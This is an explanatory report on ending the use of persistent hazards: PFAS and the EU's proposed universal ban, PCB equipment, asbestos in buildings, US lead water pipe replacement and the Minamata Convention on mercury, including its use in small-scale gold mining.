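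3M also stopped making PFOA, which it had been selling to DuPont for Teflon, so DuPont began making its own in North Carolina. In 2006 EPA persuaded eight companies, including DuPont and 3M, to join a voluntary stewardship programme. They agreed to cut PFOA emissions and the PFOA in their products by 95 per cent by 2010, and to work towards eliminating both by 2015. EPA reports that all eight met the goals. But the agreement did not bind other producers, and Chinese factories expanded their output of both PFOS and PFOA as Western companies withdrew.

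In December 2022, 3M went further and pledged to end all PFAS manufacturing by the end of 2025, and to work towards ending its use of PFAS by the same date. The PFAS it made brought in about $1.3 billion a year, a small part of its sales. Early in 2025, the company reported that it was on course to stop manufacturing in time. But it expected some of its products to contain PFAS parts from other suppliers after the deadline, because it had found no workable alternative.

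### Parkersburg and the water settlements

DuPont's Teflon plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, released PFOA into the air and the Ohio River for decades. In 1999 a local farmer whose cattle were dying sued the company. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained internal documents about PFOA, passed them to EPA and in 2001 brought a class action for people whose drinking water was contaminated. The documents helped lead to an EPA penalty against DuPont in 2005 and to the stewardship programme the following year.

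The class action ended in an unusual settlement in 2004. Both sides agreed to let three independent epidemiologists, rather than a court, decide whether PFOA caused disease. If the panel found a "probable link" to a disease, DuPont could no longer deny that PFOA was capable of causing it in class members. If it found none, residents gave up their claims over that disease.

About 69,000 people gave blood samples and health histories in 2005 and 2006, and most received $400 for taking part. Half had more than 28 parts per billion of PFOA in their blood, about seven times the typical American level. In 2011 and 2012 the panel reported probable links between PFOA and kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, the company it had spun off to run its fluorochemicals business, paid $671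 million to settle about 3,550 claims, an average of about $189,000 each.

The panel dealt with a problem that had troubled asbestos plaintiffs, who had to prove that a particular product could have caused an illness. But its work took seven years, with $70 million of settlement money available for the health project, and its findings covered only PFOA, so people exposed to GenX could not rely on them. The study also needed an exposed population large enough to reveal uncommon diseases, and few of the other PFAS are likely to have one.

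Later lawsuits have sought the cost of cleaning drinking water, which avoids having to prove that anyone is ill. Many concern firefighting foam. The largest settlements with American water systems are:

| Company | Year agreed | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 3M | 2023 | $10.3 billion, over 13 years |
| Chemours, DuPont and Corteva | 2023 | $1.185 billion |
| Tyco | 2024 | $750 million |
| BASF | 2024 | $316.5 million |

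The settlements come to about $12.6 billion. EPA estimated that meeting its 2024 limits would cost about $1.5 billion a year, so the money would cover roughly eight years. 3M announced its exit six months before it settled. It cited tighter regulation and changing customer expectations, but it also faced thousands of PFAS claims and had reason to avoid more.

### The European proposal

In January 2023 Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed a ban on PFAS under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law. It would cover the manufacture, sale and use of PFAS, and products containing more than trace amounts. The ban would start 18 months after the law took effect. Most exemptions would last 5 or 12 years beyond that, for a total of 6.5 or 13.5 years. In 2025 the five countries published a revised version that added eight sectors, including printing, machinery and military equipment.

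Two committees of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) assessed the plan. The risk committee, in its final opinion of 2 March 2026, treated PFAS as having no reliably safe level of exposure and used emissions as a stand-in for risk. It calculated that a full ban would cut emissions by 96 per cent over 30 years, or about 3.3 million tonnes. The proposed exemptions would lower that reduction to 76 per cent, allowing about 700,000 tonnes more to escape. The only exemptions for particular uses that the committee supported were those for protective equipment, which account for about 5,900 tonnes. It also accepted in principle some exemptions that apply across sectors, such as those for spare parts.

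The socio-economic committee weighs the costs of a restriction against its benefits. It adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, almost five and a half years after the formal process began, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. ECOticias' *La Agencia Europea de Sustancias y Mezclas Químicas (ECHA) respalda la restricción* (2026) reports that the committee supports a ban with justified exemptions and time to develop alternatives.

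The committee had taken the same general approach in its March draft, which gave detailed verdicts on individual uses. Covington's *ECHA launches a new public consultation on a proposed universal ban* (2026) and White & Case compare that draft with the five countries' proposal. The draft verdicts below were open to comment until May, so some may have changed in the final opinion.

| Use | Five countries' proposal | Socio-economic committee's draft |
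|---|---|---|
| **Medicine** | | |
| Active ingredients in medicines | Exempt with no end date | Exempt for a limited time only |
| Other ingredients in eye and skin treatments | 13.5 years | Evidence inconclusive; short exemption pending further study |
| Implants and other invasive devices | 13.5 years | Justified |
| Packaging for medical devices | 13.5 years | Justified for only two kinds |
| **Textiles** | | |
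| Protective equipment | 13.5 years | Justified for some risk categories |
| Articles with recycled fibres | 13.5 years | Justified in principle, but perhaps for less time |
| **Refrigeration** | | |
| Laboratory centrifuges and very cold storage | Exempt | Not justified as proposed; exempt only to avoid conflict with existing rules on fluorinated gases |

The committee opposed a permanent exemption for medicines because the five countries had never assessed the effects of banning those ingredients. Without that assessment, it could not conclude that the costs of a ban would exceed the benefits. It also held that the lack of a substitute alone did not justify an exemption, since the emissions and the wider costs matter too. It considered the choice of 5 and 12 years rather arbitrary but accepted both for practical reasons.

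The draft also covers some very small uses, such as PVDF strings on professional musicians' instruments. The committee thought an exemption for these strings could be justified, but it had no data on the costs and left the decision to politicians. It also recommended a temporary exemption for all the uses the five countries had assessed in the eight added sectors, which neither committee evaluated in detail. These sectors include seals and industrial machinery, so a large part of the economy would initially be exempt from the ban.

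ECHA must send both opinions to the European Commission by the end of 2026. The Commission must then draft an amendment to REACH and put it to a vote of the member states, after which the European Parliament and the Council can examine it. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected date for the legislation, but Covington thinks adoption is unlikely before the third quarter of that year. If the law took effect in September 2027, the general ban would begin in March 2029, and the longer exemptions would end in March 2041.

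### The case for exempting fluoropolymers

Manufacturers object mainly to the ban covering fluoropolymers, the solid plastics that include Teflon. They want these plastics left out because the molecules are too large to pass easily into living cells, and because chip factories, chemical plants and hospitals use them where other plastics would fail. The risk committee agreed that there is little evidence that fluoropolymers are toxic, build up in living things or move through the environment.

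Even so, both committees included fluoropolymers. The risk committee cited the smaller PFAS that escape when companies make or dispose of the plastics, and the tiny particles that may form as the plastics wear. The contamination in Parkersburg supports this reasoning. Residents there were exposed to PFOA that DuPont used to make Teflon, and the safety of the finished coating did not protect them.

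That supports controlling factories and waste more than it supports banning every product. The five countries proposed letting PFAS production continue under emission limits, and the socio-economic committee thought such an exemption was probably justified. But the risk committee could not say what the limits should be, because achievable emission levels differ from site to site. Until someone can set and enforce those limits, a blanket exemption for fluoropolymers would rely on controls that do not yet exist.

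The dispute over refrigerants is similar. The risk committee accepted that fluorinated gases generally have low toxicity, but they persist, travel far and make up a large share of PFAS emissions. Climate Control News' *Chemours calls for F-Gas extension* (2026) reports that Chemours backs carmakers who want more time to replace these gases in air conditioning. Campaigners counter in the EEB's *Overlap is not duplication* that gaps in EU law allow the use of up to 40,000 tonnes of them a year.

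Under a class ban, unlike separate bans, a company cannot escape the rules by changing the molecule slightly. A class ban also requires companies to explain why they need an exemption, rather than requiring officials to prove each chemical harmful. Companies could then reveal information that regulators lack, but they have reasons to withhold some of it. Covington warns its clients that ECHA will probably publish their comments, and that plaintiffs in the United States could use them in lawsuits.

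The disadvantage is that examining so many uses takes a long time. The European Court of Auditors found that the EU had started no other new procedures to restrict PFAS since the universal proposal. Some countries have acted on their own. France banned PFAS in cosmetics, ski wax and most clothing from January 2026, and Denmark set a July start for its ban on PFAS in clothing and footwear. Substitutes are comparatively easy to find for those uses, so the EU could have banned PFAS in them earlier, without waiting for a decision on microchips or heart implants.

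### Who would check?

Inspectors cannot test a jacket for 10,000 chemicals one by one. The proposal therefore sets a limit of 25 parts per billion for any single PFAS that a laboratory can measure, and 250 parts per billion for the sum of them. A third limit, 50 parts per million, covers all PFAS, including polymers. Inspectors can apply it by measuring the total fluorine in a sample. If the total exceeds the limit, the company has to show whether the fluorine comes from PFAS or from something else. The risk committee noted that laboratories may not yet be able to measure some PFAS at 25 parts per billion.

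Many EU countries are not enforcing the narrower rules that already exist. The auditors surveyed all 27 member states and found that a third had made no targeted checks for PFAS under chemicals law between 2020 and 2025. They also found that "no data, no market", the principle that companies must supply safety information before they sell a chemical, had remained largely theoretical for PFAS. The EU still lacks enough information to assess the hazard of most PFAS.

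The auditors recommend speeding up the decision on the universal ban by 2027 and the procedures for restricting harmful PFAS by 2029. They also want the Commission and member states to set up an effective system of checks. They did not examine what a ban would cost the economy, but *EU failing to protect consumers from 'forever chemicals'* (Huppe, 2026) gives an estimate of €52 billion to €84 billion a year for the health costs linked to PFAS exposure in Europe.

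## What happens to hazards already installed?

A ban on sales leaves existing equipment in place. The equipment stays until its owners replace it, unless someone pays to remove it sooner.

### How long a stock lasts

If owners retire the same share of units every year, the number left after t years is:

S(t) = S(0) × e^(−t/L)

S(0) is the number of units at the start and L is their average remaining life. If there are a million units and L is 40 years, owners retire about 2.5 per cent of the remaining units each year. Half are gone after 28 years, but about 370,000 remain after 40 years and 100,000 after 92.

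A funded programme can remove a fixed number each year on top of ordinary retirement. If that number is R, the formula becomes:

S(t) = (S(0) + RL) × e^(−t/L) − RL

With R at 100,000, the last unit goes just before the end of the ninth year.

| Years after the ban | Units left, no programme | Units left, 100,000 extra removals a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 928,000 | 639,000 |
| 6 | 861,000 | 304,000 |
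| 9 | 799,000 | 0 |
| 40 | 368,000 | 0 |
| 92 | 100,000 | 0 |

Real stocks shrink less evenly. Machines of the same age tend to wear out at about the same time, so few disappear at first and many disappear later. Removal programmes also slow towards the end, when the remaining units are those that nobody can find or whose owners refuse to cooperate. The banks of CFCs in old foam shrink similarly, but much of the gas escapes before anyone collects it.

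### PCBs in transformers and capacitors

Electrical companies used PCBs mainly in transformers, which change voltage, and capacitors, which store electric charge. PCB fluid was especially useful inside buildings, where mineral oil was a fire risk. Capacitors contained layers of metal foil and paper or plastic film soaked in PCBs. Some were small enough to fit inside a fluorescent light.

EPA's 1979 ban on PCBs exempted enclosed equipment because the fluid reaches nobody unless the tank leaks. In February 1981, an electrical fire in the basement of a state office building in Binghamton, New York, caused a transformer to leak. Soot containing PCBs, and the more toxic dioxins and furans that form when PCBs burn, spread through all 18 storeys. The building stayed closed for 13 years, and the clean-up cost more than $50 million. EPA later told owners to stop using the riskiest types of PCB transformer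 in commercial buildings by October 1990. Owners may legally keep many others running until they wear out.

Replacing the fluid does not remove all the PCBs, because they soak into the paper and wood inside a transformer and slowly seep into the new oil. Maintenance crews also used the same pumps and hoses on different transformers, which contaminated many that had never been filled with PCBs. Owners can find these only by testing the oil in each one. Most capacitors are sealed, so testing their fluid destroys them.

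The Stockholm Convention gave its members until 2025 to end the use of PCBs in equipment and until 2028 to manage PCB waste safely. The first deadline is weakly worded. Governments must make "determined efforts" to remove equipment whose fluid is more than 0.05 per cent PCBs, but need only "endeavour" to remove equipment with between 0.005 and 0.05 per cent.

UNEP estimated in 2017 that the world had started with about 17 million tonnes of PCB oils and contaminated equipment, and that 14 million tonnes remained. Most of that weight is steel and ordinary oil, since manufacturers made well under 2 million tonnes of PCBs in total. In 2022 Lisa Melymuk and colleagues estimated that more than 10 million tonnes were left and judged that at most 30 per cent of countries were on course to meet the 2028 deadline. Clearing 10 million tonnes by then would have meant disposing of about 1.7 million tonnes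 a year, whereas UNEP's figures imply that only about 3 million tonnes had been dealt with in total by 2017.

Melymuk's team also found that Czechia and the Canadian province of Ontario had cut their stocks of pure PCBs by 99 per cent in ten years. The United States, which has not joined the convention and sets no general end date for PCB transformers, had cut its stock by only about 3 per cent since 2006. The true American figure may be higher because records are poor, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. A deadline helps less in a country that has no plant that can destroy PCBs, and most of the remaining stock is in countries that cannot manage the waste themselves.

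### When is it safer to leave asbestos alone?

Asbestos is dangerous when people breathe its fibres. A cement sheet or a painted insulating board in good condition holds the fibres tightly, while crumbling pipe insulation sheds them whenever someone brushes against it. Drilling, breaking or ripping out even an undamaged board can release many more fibres than the board would have shed in years of ordinary use.

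An invented example shows how the choice can go either way. Fifty people each work in a building for 1,800 hours a year. Multiplying people by hours and by fibres per cubic centimetre of air gives a rough measure of total exposure.

| Choice | Fibres per cubic centimetre | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Leave sound boards for 30 years | 0.0002 | 540 |
| Leave damaged boards for 30 years | 0.002 | 5,400 |
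| Remove them carelessly | 1 for five workers over 80 hours each; 0.005 for the occupants during the next year | 850 |
| Remove them carefully | 0.1 inside the masks of five workers over 80 hours each; none afterwards | 40 |

On these numbers, careless removal is worse than leaving sound boards alone but much better than leaving damaged ones. Careful removal is best for both sound and damaged boards, so the argument for leaving asbestos in place depends on the cost of careful removal and on doubts about whether contractors will do it. The total also doesn't show that five workers receive all the exposure in the last case, and that they may do the same job every month.

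Leaving asbestos in place usually only postpones its removal, because someone has to take it out before demolition. In the meantime, electricians and plumbers may cut into it without knowing. Schools have more reason than offices to remove damaged asbestos boards early, because exposure is more dangerous for children. Britain's Committee on Carcinogenicity, which advises the government, estimated in 2013 that a child first exposed at age five is about five times as likely to develop mesothelioma over a lifetime as an adult first exposed to the same amount at 30.

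Britain mostly manages its asbestos in place. Whoever is responsible for maintaining a non-domestic building must find out whether it contains asbestos, record where it is, check its condition and warn anyone who might disturb it. The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace regulator, advises leaving asbestos undisturbed if it is in good condition. In 2022 a parliamentary committee asked for a 40-year deadline to remove asbestos from public and commercial buildings, around 300,000 of which contain it. The government refused to set one, partly because removing more asbestos could increase exposure. Without a deadline, the number of buildings containing asbestos falls only as owners demolish or refurbish them. If the affected buildings had an average of 60 years left, about half would still be standing after 40 years.

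Poland banned asbestos in 1997 and later set a goal of removing all of it by the end of 2032. Most Polish asbestos is in corrugated cement roofing, which makes removal more sensible than it would be for asbestos boards inside a British office. Roofs weather and can't stay sound forever, and workers can wet the sheets and unscrew them whole without releasing many fibres. Local authorities list the roofs, and public grants pay for removal, transport and burial in landfill.

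Poland's programme is far behind schedule. By the early 2020s the national database listed roughly 8 million tonnes of asbestos products, and owners had removed less than a fifth. The original estimate of the stock was about 14.5 million tonnes, so either that estimate was too high or many roofs are missing from the database. For most of the programme, the grants did not cover a new roof, which usually costs the household more than removing the old one. Unlike Britain, Poland has a deadline and a national database, but it has not provided enough money to meet the deadline.

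### Finding the lead pipes

Lead water pipes are buried, and often nobody recorded which pipes are lead. According to EPA's *Service Line Inventory*, American utilities must now classify each service line as lead, non-lead, unknown, or galvanised pipe that may have picked up lead from an older pipe upstream.

The latest official estimate is still about 4 million service lines that need replacing, based on state data up to the end of 2025 (Kramer 2026, *Fiscal Year 2026 Lead Service Line Replacement Allotments*). The estimate is sensitive to how many pipes of unknown material EPA assumes are lead. NRDC counts more than 24 million of these pipes, and EPA expects about 1 million of them, or roughly one in 24, to be lead. The national total would be 6 million if one in eight were lead, and 9 million, EPA's previous estimate, if one in four were.

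NRDC also notes that the old estimate appears to have included lines whose only lead part was a gooseneck, a short bent connector at the water main. The new estimate leaves them out, although goosenecks can also put lead in the water. Records can also overcount lead lines. New York City's water department reports in *DEP Releases Lead Service Line Replacement Plan Two Years Ahead of Schedule* that many lines identified as lead turned out to be something else.

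The count affects how much federal money each state gets. A 2021 law provided $15 billion for replacing lead pipes, and EPA divides each year's share among the states based on how many lead pipes it estimates they have. A state that fails to find its pipes gets less help to replace them. Kramer reports that Congress moved $125 million of the 2026 money to wildfire management, leaving $2.875 billion for that year.

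### Why replacing half a pipe can make things worse

Utilities typically pay to replace the part of a lead pipe between the main and the kerb or meter, and the property owner pays for the rest, according to Brookings' *What would it cost to replace all the nation's lead water pipes?* In some places, such as Lansing, Michigan, the utility owns the whole line up to the meter. The division is awkward because many owners never chose lead. Chicago, for example, required lead service lines until Congress banned new ones in 1986.

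For decades, federal rules allowed utilities to replace only their own part of a lead water pipe. Rolnick, Thompson and colleagues (2025) explain in *American Water Works Association v. EPA (Lead and Copper Rule Improvements)* that the 1991 rule put no limit on lead in tap water. A utility had to act only if more than a tenth of the taps it sampled had over 15 parts per billion. It then had to replace 7 per cent of its lead lines a year, but only the parts it owned. It also had to offer to replace the customers' parts. If a customer declined, their section of lead pipe stayed in place, joined to the new pipe.

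Replacing only part of a lead pipe can raise the amount of lead at the tap. Minerals from the water form a crust inside an old pipe that partly separates the metal from the water. Cutting the pipe shakes pieces of the crust loose, and they carry lead into the house for weeks or months. Joining copper directly to the remaining lead does harm more slowly, because the two metals and the water act as a weak battery that corrodes the lead near the joint. EPA has required full replacements since its 2021 rule, and Illinois law forbids partial ones.

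Full replacement requires access to private land. Digging up a whole street at once is usually cheapest, but the utility needs permission from every owner, and one absent landlord can mean a property is left out.

### Newark and Chicago

Newark, New Jersey, first charged owners $1,000 to replace a lead service line, work that could cost up to $7,000. The city acknowledges in *Newark's Lead Service Line Replacement Program Is a Model for the Nation* that few signed up, largely because of the charge. In August 2019 it arranged a $120 million bond to cover the full cost, and a revised lease with the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey was to bring in $155 million to repay it. Removing the charge and funding all the work in advance shortened the planned timetable from eight years to less than three.

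The city council also made it compulsory for owners to sign up. The Chicago Fed's *Lead Service Line Replacement* (2022) reports that Newark finished in February 2022, after replacing 24,000 lines at about $8,000 each. The city later put the number at over 23,000. In October 2024 federal prosecutors charged two managers at one of the contractors with fraud, alleging that they had left lead pipes in the ground and sent the city false records. A buried pipe is hard to check once the hole is filled, and a contractor paid by the line has a reason to hurry.

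Chicago has far more lead pipes and has replaced them much more slowly. By the end of 2025 it had replaced 15,000 of an estimated 412,000, according to NRDC's *Replace the Pipes, Invest in People* (2026). That is about 3,000 a year, or 0.7 per cent of the stock. At that rate, the formula above gives an average life of 137 years, and half the pipes would still be there in 95 years.

Inside Climate News' *Why Is It So Expensive to Replace Lead Pipes in Chicago?*, a joint investigation with Grist and the radio station WBEZ, found that crews replaced most of the 15,000 lead pipes one at a time, usually after a leak or break. Only 3 per cent of the replacements came from projects that covered a whole block. Although Chicago had a removal programme, most of its replacements were close to ordinary retirement, in which a pipe is replaced when it fails.

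| Place or estimate | Average cost of a full replacement |
|---|---|
| EPA's national estimate (2019) | $4,700 |
| Newark | About $8,000 |
| CDM Smith's national estimate | $12,500 |
| 18 other cities with many lead pipes | $6,000 to $25,000 |
| Chicago | About $31,000 |

CDM Smith is an engineering firm that works for many cities. EPA's figure, from its *Strategies to Achieve Full Lead Service Line Replacement* (2019), is an average within a range of $1,200 to $12,300. Every city in the journalists' survey reported an average higher than EPA's.

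Chicago officials blame the high cost of replacements on labour and on vague early contracts, which led plumbers to bid for the worst case. Wages explain little of the difference from New York, where a union plumber's base rate is $121 an hour, compared with about $100 in Chicago, but a replacement costs less than half as much. The contracts are a more convincing explanation, as are the permits, which one couple heard could cost them $5,000 to $7,000. They called 14 plumbers before finding one who would do the job for $22,000.

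Working block by block might save less than its supporters hope. Milwaukee saves nearly $2,000 a line this way, but Chicago's water department put the cost of its block projects at about $34,000 a line, more than its average for all replacements, and did not explain the discrepancy. Money is not the only constraint. WTTW News' *Crews Have Replaced Less Than 4% of Lead Service Lines* reports that Chicago borrowed $325 million from the federal government in 2023 and had spent no more than $90 million of it when officials briefed the council.

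Replacing Chicago's 412,000 lead lines would cost $12.8 billion at $31,000 each, or $3.3 billion at Newark's price. The city's plan would finish in 2076, about 30 years after the federal deadline, according to Inside Climate News' *Chicago's Plan to Replace Lead Pipes Puts It 30 Years Behind*. In May 2026, at the water department's request, the Illinois legislature passed a bill to let city plumbers work on private lines without the owner's permission. That would remove one of the obstacles Newark dealt with in 2019, but the cost would remain.

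### The ten-year rule

EPA's 2024 rule requires utilities to replace lead lines even if their water passes its tests. They must replace the whole pipe, from the main to the building, and most have until 2037 to finish.

EPA based the deadline on how fast large utilities had replaced pipes. NRDC's *Final Brief of Respondent-Intervenors* (2026), which defends the rule in court, explains the calculation. The fastest utility had replaced 144 pipes a year for every 1,000 connections. EPA thought one exceptional city should not set the standard, so it chose the 95th percentile, which was 39 a year.

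A utility working at that rate replaces 390 lines per 1,000 connections in ten years. At least 98 per cent of water systems have few enough lead pipes to finish in that time. The others may take longer if they keep up the rate. Chicago would have to replace about 20,000 lines a year for some 20 years. That is nearly seven times its recent pace but, relative to population, less than a third of the rate Newark achieved.

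The rule leaves two large gaps. Utilities do not have to pay for the part of the pipe they do not own, and they do not have to replace a line if they need the owner's consent and the owner refuses. They must ask again only when the property gets a new owner. New York plans to replace lead lines for free when it disturbs them during work on a water main, but otherwise to ask homeowners to pay, perhaps with a loan. The city says its own contracts cost 25 to 50 per cent more than homeowners would pay. Owners in Newark were reluctant to pay even $1,000, which suggests that few will volunteer.

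EPA expects the rule to cost $1.5 billion to $2 billion a year and bring benefits worth $13.5 billion to $25.1 billion. The benefits include up to 1,483 fewer early deaths a year from heart disease. EPA made these estimates when it thought there were more than 9 million lead lines. If there are only 4 million, the costs and benefits will both be smaller, but their ratio may not change much.

### The utilities' challenge

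The American Water Works Association (AWWA), the utilities' trade body, says it also wants every lead pipe gone, and called for their complete removal in 2017. But it is asking the D.C. Circuit to send the rule back to EPA. AWWA (2025) raises objections about private property, the timetable and the cost.

The first depends on the meaning of "control". The Safe Drinking Water Act lets EPA regulate pipes and other facilities "under control of the operator" of a water system. EPA decided that a utility controls a pipe if it can legally and physically access the pipe to replace it. AWWA argues that control means ownership, because otherwise a utility's duties would expand and contract "like an accordion" whenever an owner gave or withdrew permission.

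NRDC answers that Congress used the word "owned" elsewhere in the act and could have used it here. It also points to Camden, New Jersey, where a private company runs a water system that the city owns. If control meant ownership, some or all of Camden's system could fall outside federal drinking-water law. These are strong arguments that control and ownership differ, but they do not prove that access amounts to control. A company that runs a city's pipes every day has far more authority over them than a utility that may enter a garden once, with permission, to dig.

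AWWA calculates that 40 per cent of water systems would miss the deadline at their recent rates. NRDC replies that most of those programmes were voluntary or aimed only at the old target of 7 per cent a year, so they don't show how fast utilities could work under a deadline. That is fair, and Newark supports it. But about 19 in 20 of the large utilities in EPA's data had not reached the 95th percentile rate. Many have few lead pipes and will not need to reach it, but those with the most will all be looking for plumbers at the same time. One large union told EPA that it could train enough workers within ten years.

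The cost dispute is partly about the number of pipes. AWWA's estimate is more than $100 billion, according to CDM Smith's *Challenges to the LCRI*. At $12,500 each, replacing 9 million lines would cost $112 billion and replacing 4 million would cost $50 billion. Even the lower total is more than three times the $15 billion that Congress provided. Much of that money comes as loans, which utilities repay from water bills, though EPA requires 49 per cent of it to go to disadvantaged communities as grants or other subsidies. The agency expects the rule to add an average of $1 to $67 a year to a household's costs, depending on the size of the water system.

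The Trump administration has kept the Biden-era lead pipe rule and is defending it in court, with support from nine states and the District of Columbia. Its commitment to the timetable is less certain. EPA issued guidance on finding and replacing lead pipes in August 2026, and Willson (2026) reports in *EPA finalizes lead pipe guidance over enviro objections* that critics complained it offered utilities ways to delay. Some cities are looking for someone else to pay. Columbus, Ohio, for example, sued lead pipe manufacturers in April 2026.

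The D.C. Circuit heard the utilities' case on 30 September 2026, and no news of a decision had appeared by early December. If the court strikes down the rule, utilities would probably go back to the 2021 version, which requires replacement only where tests find too much lead. Chicago based its plan for 2076 on that older rule.

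## Why have mercury and coal power proved harder to end?

American plumbers are no longer allowed to install lead pipes, but small-scale gold miners still buy mercury every week, and power companies are still building coal plants. International agreements cover both practices but set no end date for either.

### One treaty, five kinds of duty

The Minamata Convention is named after a Japanese city where mercury waste from a chemical factory poisoned thousands of people who ate local fish. It took effect in August 2017 and has 153 parties. The treaty text (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Minamata Convention on Mercury*, 2017) and later amendments treat the uses and sources of mercury very differently.

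| Area | Main duty | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Products | End the manufacture, import and export of listed products | 2020 for most batteries and thermometers; 2025 to 2027 for the last general-purpose fluorescent lamps; 2034 for dental amalgam |
| Industrial processes | Stop using mercury in listed processes | 2018 for acetaldehyde; 2025 for chlorine; none yet for the main ingredient of PVC |
| Mining and trade | Open no new mercury mines, close existing ones, and export mercury only with the importing country's written consent | Mines must close within 15 years of a country joining |
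| Emissions to air | Require the best available techniques at new plants, and at least one of five kinds of measure at old ones | Controls within 5 years for new plants and 10 for old ones; no end date |
| Small-scale gold mining | Reduce mercury use and eliminate it "where feasible" | None |

Gold miners can still get mercury legally under the treaty's trade rules. The rules bar supplying them with mercury from dedicated mines or surplus mercury from closed chlorine plants. But the treaty still allows mercury to be used in gold mining, so a company can export recycled mercury for that purpose if the importing government agrees. The trade rules also cover only metallic mercury, not its compounds. In November 2025 the treaty's members set up an expert group to consider whether to restrict trade in compounds too.

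### Why lamps and thermometers got end dates

Digital thermometers and LED lamps already did the same jobs as the mercury versions when governments set most of the phase-out dates. Relatively few factories made the mercury products, and customs officers could look for them at the border. Most buyers would take whatever the shops sold. The bans did not apply to existing lamps and thermometers, so nobody had to replace one that still worked.

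Governments began with the easiest products. The 2020 deadline for compact fluorescent lamps, for example, applied only to smaller ones with more than 5 milligrams of mercury. Amendments in 2022 and 2023 extended the bans to the remaining lamps and to products such as wheel weights and photographic film, according to the Minamata Convention's *Adopted amendments to annexes A and B*. A country that needs more time can register a five-year exemption and ask for one extension. The Council of the European Union's *Sixth meeting of the Conference of the Parties (COP6)* (2025) reports that Bangladesh, India and Thailand received extensions to 2030 for some products.

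Dental amalgam, a filling material made of mercury and silver, was harder to agree on. Under the 2013 treaty, governments agreed only to phase it down by taking at least two of nine listed measures, such as preventing tooth decay or training dentists to use other materials. By 2025 about 50 countries had ended its use, according to Global Health NOW's *Movement to Phase-Out Mercury in Dental Fillings Notches a Win* (2025). African governments, worried that their countries would become a dumping ground for it, proposed 2030 as the worldwide end date.

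According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), all but two countries in the negotiating group wanted a phase-out date of 2030. One of the two wanted no date but gave way, and the other held out for 2034 and got it. Britain, Iran and Singapore had raised concerns about the cost to their public dental services. The FDI World Dental Federation's *COP6 decision on dental amalgam secures an equity-focused, patient-centred approach* (2025) credits the federation's lobbying for the later date and for an exemption.

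That exemption is broad, since the Minamata Convention's *Decision MC-6/3* (2025) lets amalgam stay on the market after 2034 for use when a dentist considers it necessary for the patient. Governments will review the exemption at a later conference. The amendment takes effect in March 2027, but a country can opt out by notifying the UN, as China did with the 2023 amendments. Members of the Montreal Protocol cannot opt out of its adjustments in this way.

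### How China delayed a date for PVC

The largest remaining industrial use of mercury is in making vinyl chloride, the main ingredient of PVC. Chinese producers make much of theirs from coal. They turn coal into acetylene and combine it with hydrogen chloride over a mercury catalyst:

C₂H₂ + HCl → CH₂=CHCl

Most other countries make vinyl chloride from ethylene, which comes from oil or gas, and need no mercury. Under the treaty, vinyl chloride plants must stop using mercury five years after governments formally agree that mercury-free catalysts are technically and economically feasible. In 2025 the European Union, Norway and the United States proposed making that agreement, which would have set an end date of 2030. China, which has about 70 plants still using mercury, refused to accept the evidence. The treaty's members have never agreed on a rule for voting on such matters, so one country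 could block the decision. They will discuss it again in June 2027.

The treaty has always included a 2025 deadline for chlorine plants to stop using mercury, and this has worked better. Mercury emissions from these plants fell by 49 per cent between 2010 and 2022. However, Mexico will miss the deadline, and the treaty's compliance committee has recommended that it finish the phase-out by 2028.

### Why a gold miner uses mercury

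About 15 million people in more than 80 countries mine gold by hand or with simple machines, producing up to a fifth of the world's supply. *Mercury and artisanal and small-scale gold mining* (Keane, Bernaudat et al., 2023) explains why most of them rely on mercury. A miner mixes it with crushed ore, and it binds to the gold to form a soft lump called amalgam. Heating the amalgam drives off the mercury as vapour and leaves the gold, which the miner can sell the same day. The miner, and often the family and neighbours, breathe the vapour.

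Mercury costs very little compared with the gold it helps miners extract. *Utilization of borax and its impact on the income and the livelihood* surveyed 161 people in Uganda, and most said they paid 1,000 shillings, or roughly 27 US cents, for a gram of mercury. Across the 18 countries that Keane and colleagues examined, miners used about 1.3 grams of mercury for each gram of gold. At the Ugandan price, that much mercury costs about 35 cents. With gold at $4,000 an ounce, a gram of gold is worth about $129 on the world market, although miners receive less. Even if the price of mercury rose tenfold, the mercury would cost less than 3 per cent of the gold's market value.

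In the Ugandan survey, 24 people got all their mercury free and another eight got some of it free. Gold buyers and processing centres in many countries supply mercury free or on credit, and in return expect to buy the gold or keep the leftover ore. A miner who gives up mercury may therefore also lose a lender and a buyer for the gold.

Other methods can recover more gold than mercury does. Shaking tables and sluices separate gold by weight, and miners can then melt a rich concentrate with borax, which helps the gold separate from other minerals. But the equipment has to suit the local ore, and someone has to know how to use it. Miners also have to pay for it up front, and few banks will lend to a miner with no licence or title to the land. Aid programmes have promoted mercury-free methods since the 1980s, yet Keane and colleagues found these methods mainly at a few sites with international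 support.

The treaty's main fund is small relative to the problem. The Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects in poorer countries, allocated $155.5 million to all its mercury work between mid-2022 and mid-2025. That would have been about $10 per gold miner if all of it had gone to them.

Governments also know little about the miners, because so many work without licences and have good reason to avoid officials, particularly where using mercury is illegal. Of the 18 countries, only Laos could estimate how much mercury was traded there each year. Madagascar's estimate of its mercury use rose more than tenfold after researchers visited mining areas and found unrecorded dredging operations.

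### A duty to write a plan

A government with more than "insignificant" small-scale gold mining must write a national action plan and review it every three years. The plan must include steps to eliminate four especially dangerous practices, such as burning amalgam in the open or in residential areas. It must also set reduction targets, but each government chooses its own.

The 18 plans that Keane and colleagues reviewed aimed to cut mercury use by 70 per cent by 2030. But the countries that submitted them used an estimated 352 tonnes a year, compared with about 2,059 tonnes worldwide. Of the ten largest users, only Ecuador had submitted a plan by the time of the study.

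The 2025 conference added guidance on tracing gold and on consulting Indigenous peoples, but set no end date for mercury use in gold mining. Record gold prices and the involvement of organised crime had made the problem worse. *Quick Views on the Minamata Convention on Mercury* (2025), by the campaign group International Pollutants Elimination Network (IPEN), calls on governments to stop allowing this use by 2032 and to end the legal mercury trade. It cites reports from some governments that miners switch away from mercury more readily when it is scarce and expensive.

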